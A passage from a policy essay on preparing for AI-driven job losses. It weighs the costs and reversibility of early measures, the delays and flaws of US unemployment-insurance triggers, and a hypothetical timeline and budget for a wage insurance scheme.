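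Programmes also cost money and may not work. Solon and Phil Gramm, a former US senator, argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions idle. The reviews of US training programmes that Dynan and colleagues cite give this argument some support, as they find mixed results overall. Programmes tied closely to local employers did much better. Gimbel wrote in December 2025 that there was no sign yet of mass disruption from AI. In *Workforce policy for the age of AI*, Brookings expects uneven effects and prefers targeted policy to sweeping intervention. Targeted policy is easier to design once it is clear where the effects fall.

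Early measures can also be hard to undo, as with OSHA's outdated industry standards and the Australian states' veto over the consumption tax rate. Vested interests can form around an early policy as well as around the absence of one. People who receive a benefit will defend it, and companies that have paid to comply with a rule will defend the rule because they don't want cheaper competitors.

If a government waits, its central bank can still cut interest rates within days. But Korinek calls monetary policy a blunt instrument for job losses concentrated in particular sectors, and considers taxes and spending, which take longer to change, the right response.

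These arguments are strong against a large, permanent, AI-specific programme adopted today, but much weaker against work that a government can reverse. Drafting a bill, testing earnings records and hiring 40 model evaluators cost little, and a government that changes its mind loses mainly salaries. Other steps are useful regardless of AI's effects. Faster unemployment systems will be useful in the next ordinary recession and as companies continue to move jobs abroad. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* makes this point about workers who need help today. Gene Sperling, in Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, favours policies that a government can adjust or speed up as disruption unfolds.

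Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, help with measures that are harder to reverse. But they can fail to end a temporary measure, or can end one that may soon be needed. Congress extended the 2017 US income tax cuts, which were due to expire after 2025. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which included the only federal wage insurance in the United States, did expire. Workers who lost their jobs after 30 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, cannot claim it. A better clause would stop new claims on the expiry date but keep the office, the software and the legal power to share earnings records.

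### Triggers and their record

A trigger looks like the ideal compromise because the legislature does the slow work now and spends money only if the harm occurs. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes national unemployment insurance that expands automatically when layoffs spike. The United States has used this kind of trigger for more than 50 years.

Congress created the Extended Benefits programme in 1970 to add weeks of unemployment insurance, usually 13, in states with high unemployment. Anthropic observes that its triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well, problems that stem from the programme's design.

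The standard trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, the share of insured workers drawing regular benefits. The rate must average at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and be at least 20 percent higher than in the same period of the previous two years. It excludes people who never qualified for benefits and those who have used them up, so it can fall while long-term unemployment rises. Few states reached the threshold in the 1990–91 recession. Congress passed emergency benefits in November 1991, eight months after the recession had officially ended. The rate may now be becoming less reliable as an indicator. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that benefit claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment.

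Since 1993, states have been able to add a second trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate. The rate must average at least 6.5 percent over three months and be at least 10 percent higher than in the same period of one of the previous two years. Most states had not adopted this trigger when the 2008 recession began, partly because they normally pay half the cost.

Even this better indicator takes time. Suppose unemployment in a state jumps from 5 to 8 percent in July and stays there. The three-month average is 6 percent in July and 7 percent in August. The August figure comes out in the second half of September, and the extra benefits start about three weeks later, in mid-October. This three-and-a-half-month delay does little harm, because people laid off in July still have regular benefits until the end of the year. It would matter a great deal for help that people need right after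 losing a job. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation come in the first year of a recession.

If unemployment instead rose from 4.5 percent by 0.1 percentage points a month, the trigger would take 21 months to fire. By then, roughly 3.4 million more people would be out of work across the United States.

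The comparison with earlier years causes a different problem, because it ends the benefits when unemployment stops rising, even if unemployment stays high. California lost its extended benefits in May 2012 with unemployment still above 10 percent, even though Congress had already let states look back three years instead of two. In the July example, the benefits would end about two years later with nobody back at work. Such a rule suits recessions, but if job losses were permanent, it would cut off support just as that became clear.

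A threshold can also be too high to be useful. Anthropic's second tier begins at roughly 10 percent unemployment, a level the US has reached in only three episodes since the Second World War. In the rapid-progress scenario from Karger and colleagues' survey of economists, unemployment rises only to 6 percent while about 10 million people leave the labour force, so neither the 6.5 percent trigger nor the 10 percent tier would be reached. A layoff trigger would miss companies that shrink by not hiring. Capital's share of income, which Dynan and colleagues suggest as a trigger for share purchases, is closer to the real concern, but statisticians revise it for years.

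Finally, a legislature can change or repeal a trigger before anyone benefits from it, because a dormant measure has no beneficiaries yet but does have opponents who can see what they would lose. In August 1981, a month into a recession, Congress abolished the national trigger for extended unemployment benefits and raised the main state threshold from 4 to 5 percent. The 2010 health reform created a board to propose savings if Medicare spending grew too quickly. Spending never grew fast enough to require proposals, the board never had a member, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

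All this favours a trigger that expands a small working programme over one that creates a programme from nothing. A working programme keeps its staff and software in use, and the people it pays will notice if someone tries to abolish it. The trigger should use monthly figures and a fixed level, regardless of how recent years compare. It should start with a modest increase at a low threshold, so that a false alarm costs little. For safety measures, the equivalent trigger is a test result certified by a named body, since METR could call it only "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed one of the company's own thresholds.

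### A wage insurance plan from January 2027

The invented country's wage insurance scheme had a lead time of 70 months, including 30 between a commission's report and a bill. Suppose its government skips the commission because other countries have already tried the idea, starts in January 2027, and runs a pilot while parliament debates the law.

| Date | What exists | Who gets money |
|---|---|---|
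| July 2027, after 6 months | A team of 40 in the unemployment office, a published bill, and a dry run on 2,000 people who lost jobs in 2025 | Nobody |
| July 2028, after 18 months | A pilot that began paying in January 2028, with first results on employment due that autumn | 5,000 workers in three regions |
| January 2031, after 48 months | A national scheme under a law passed in July 2029, with a trigger | Any laid-off worker whose new pay is at least 10 percent lower |

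The dry run is the cheapest useful step. The team works out what people who made claims in the past would have received, and checks how often their earnings records are missing or late. The ministry runs the pilot from its existing budget for employment trials (a government without that power would need to pass a short pilot law first). A lottery picks half of the 10,000 people who qualify, so researchers can compare them with the other half. With average payments of 400 a month for two years, the pilot costs at most 48 million. If it doesn't help people back to work, the government can withdraw the bill before the vote.

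Workers qualify for the national scheme if they were laid off and now earn less, whether or not AI was the cause. This avoids the kind of test that drove up losses in Britain's pandemic grants. It also means including people whom AI did not affect, but that is necessary to make the scheme workable. If 100,000 laid-off workers join each year, about 200,000 receive payments at any time, at a cost of 960 million a year. With 10 million employees earning an average of 4,000 a month, adding 0.2 percent to the existing payroll contribution covers this, so the scheme can start before there is a levy on AI companies. If claims tripled, the scheme would need 0.6 percent, and the government would want the levy in place by then.

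If the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job stays 2 percentage points below its 2026 average for three months, the trigger raises the maximum payment and extends payments from two years to three. Using that age group leaves out most students and pensioners. Comparing with a fixed year means the extra support continues if the jobs don't return. The scheme stops taking new claims at the end of 2036 unless parliament renews it, but the earnings records and the office remain.

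By the readiness formula, a scheme with a median lead time of four years has a 77 percent chance of paying nationwide before the threshold under Ord's window, and a 13 percent chance under the short window. These figures assume no delay between AI reaching the threshold and the job losses. If large losses came in early 2029, the national scheme would not be ready, but the country would have tested software, trained staff and a bill that parliament could pass in days, which is more than Britain had when it announced furlough.

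The vote in July 2029 is the date most likely to slip. If the bill took three years to pass, as the EU's AI Act did, national payments would start in January 2032. The last pilot payments would have ended in the middle of 2030, so the government should budget from the start to keep the pilot office open for another 18 months.
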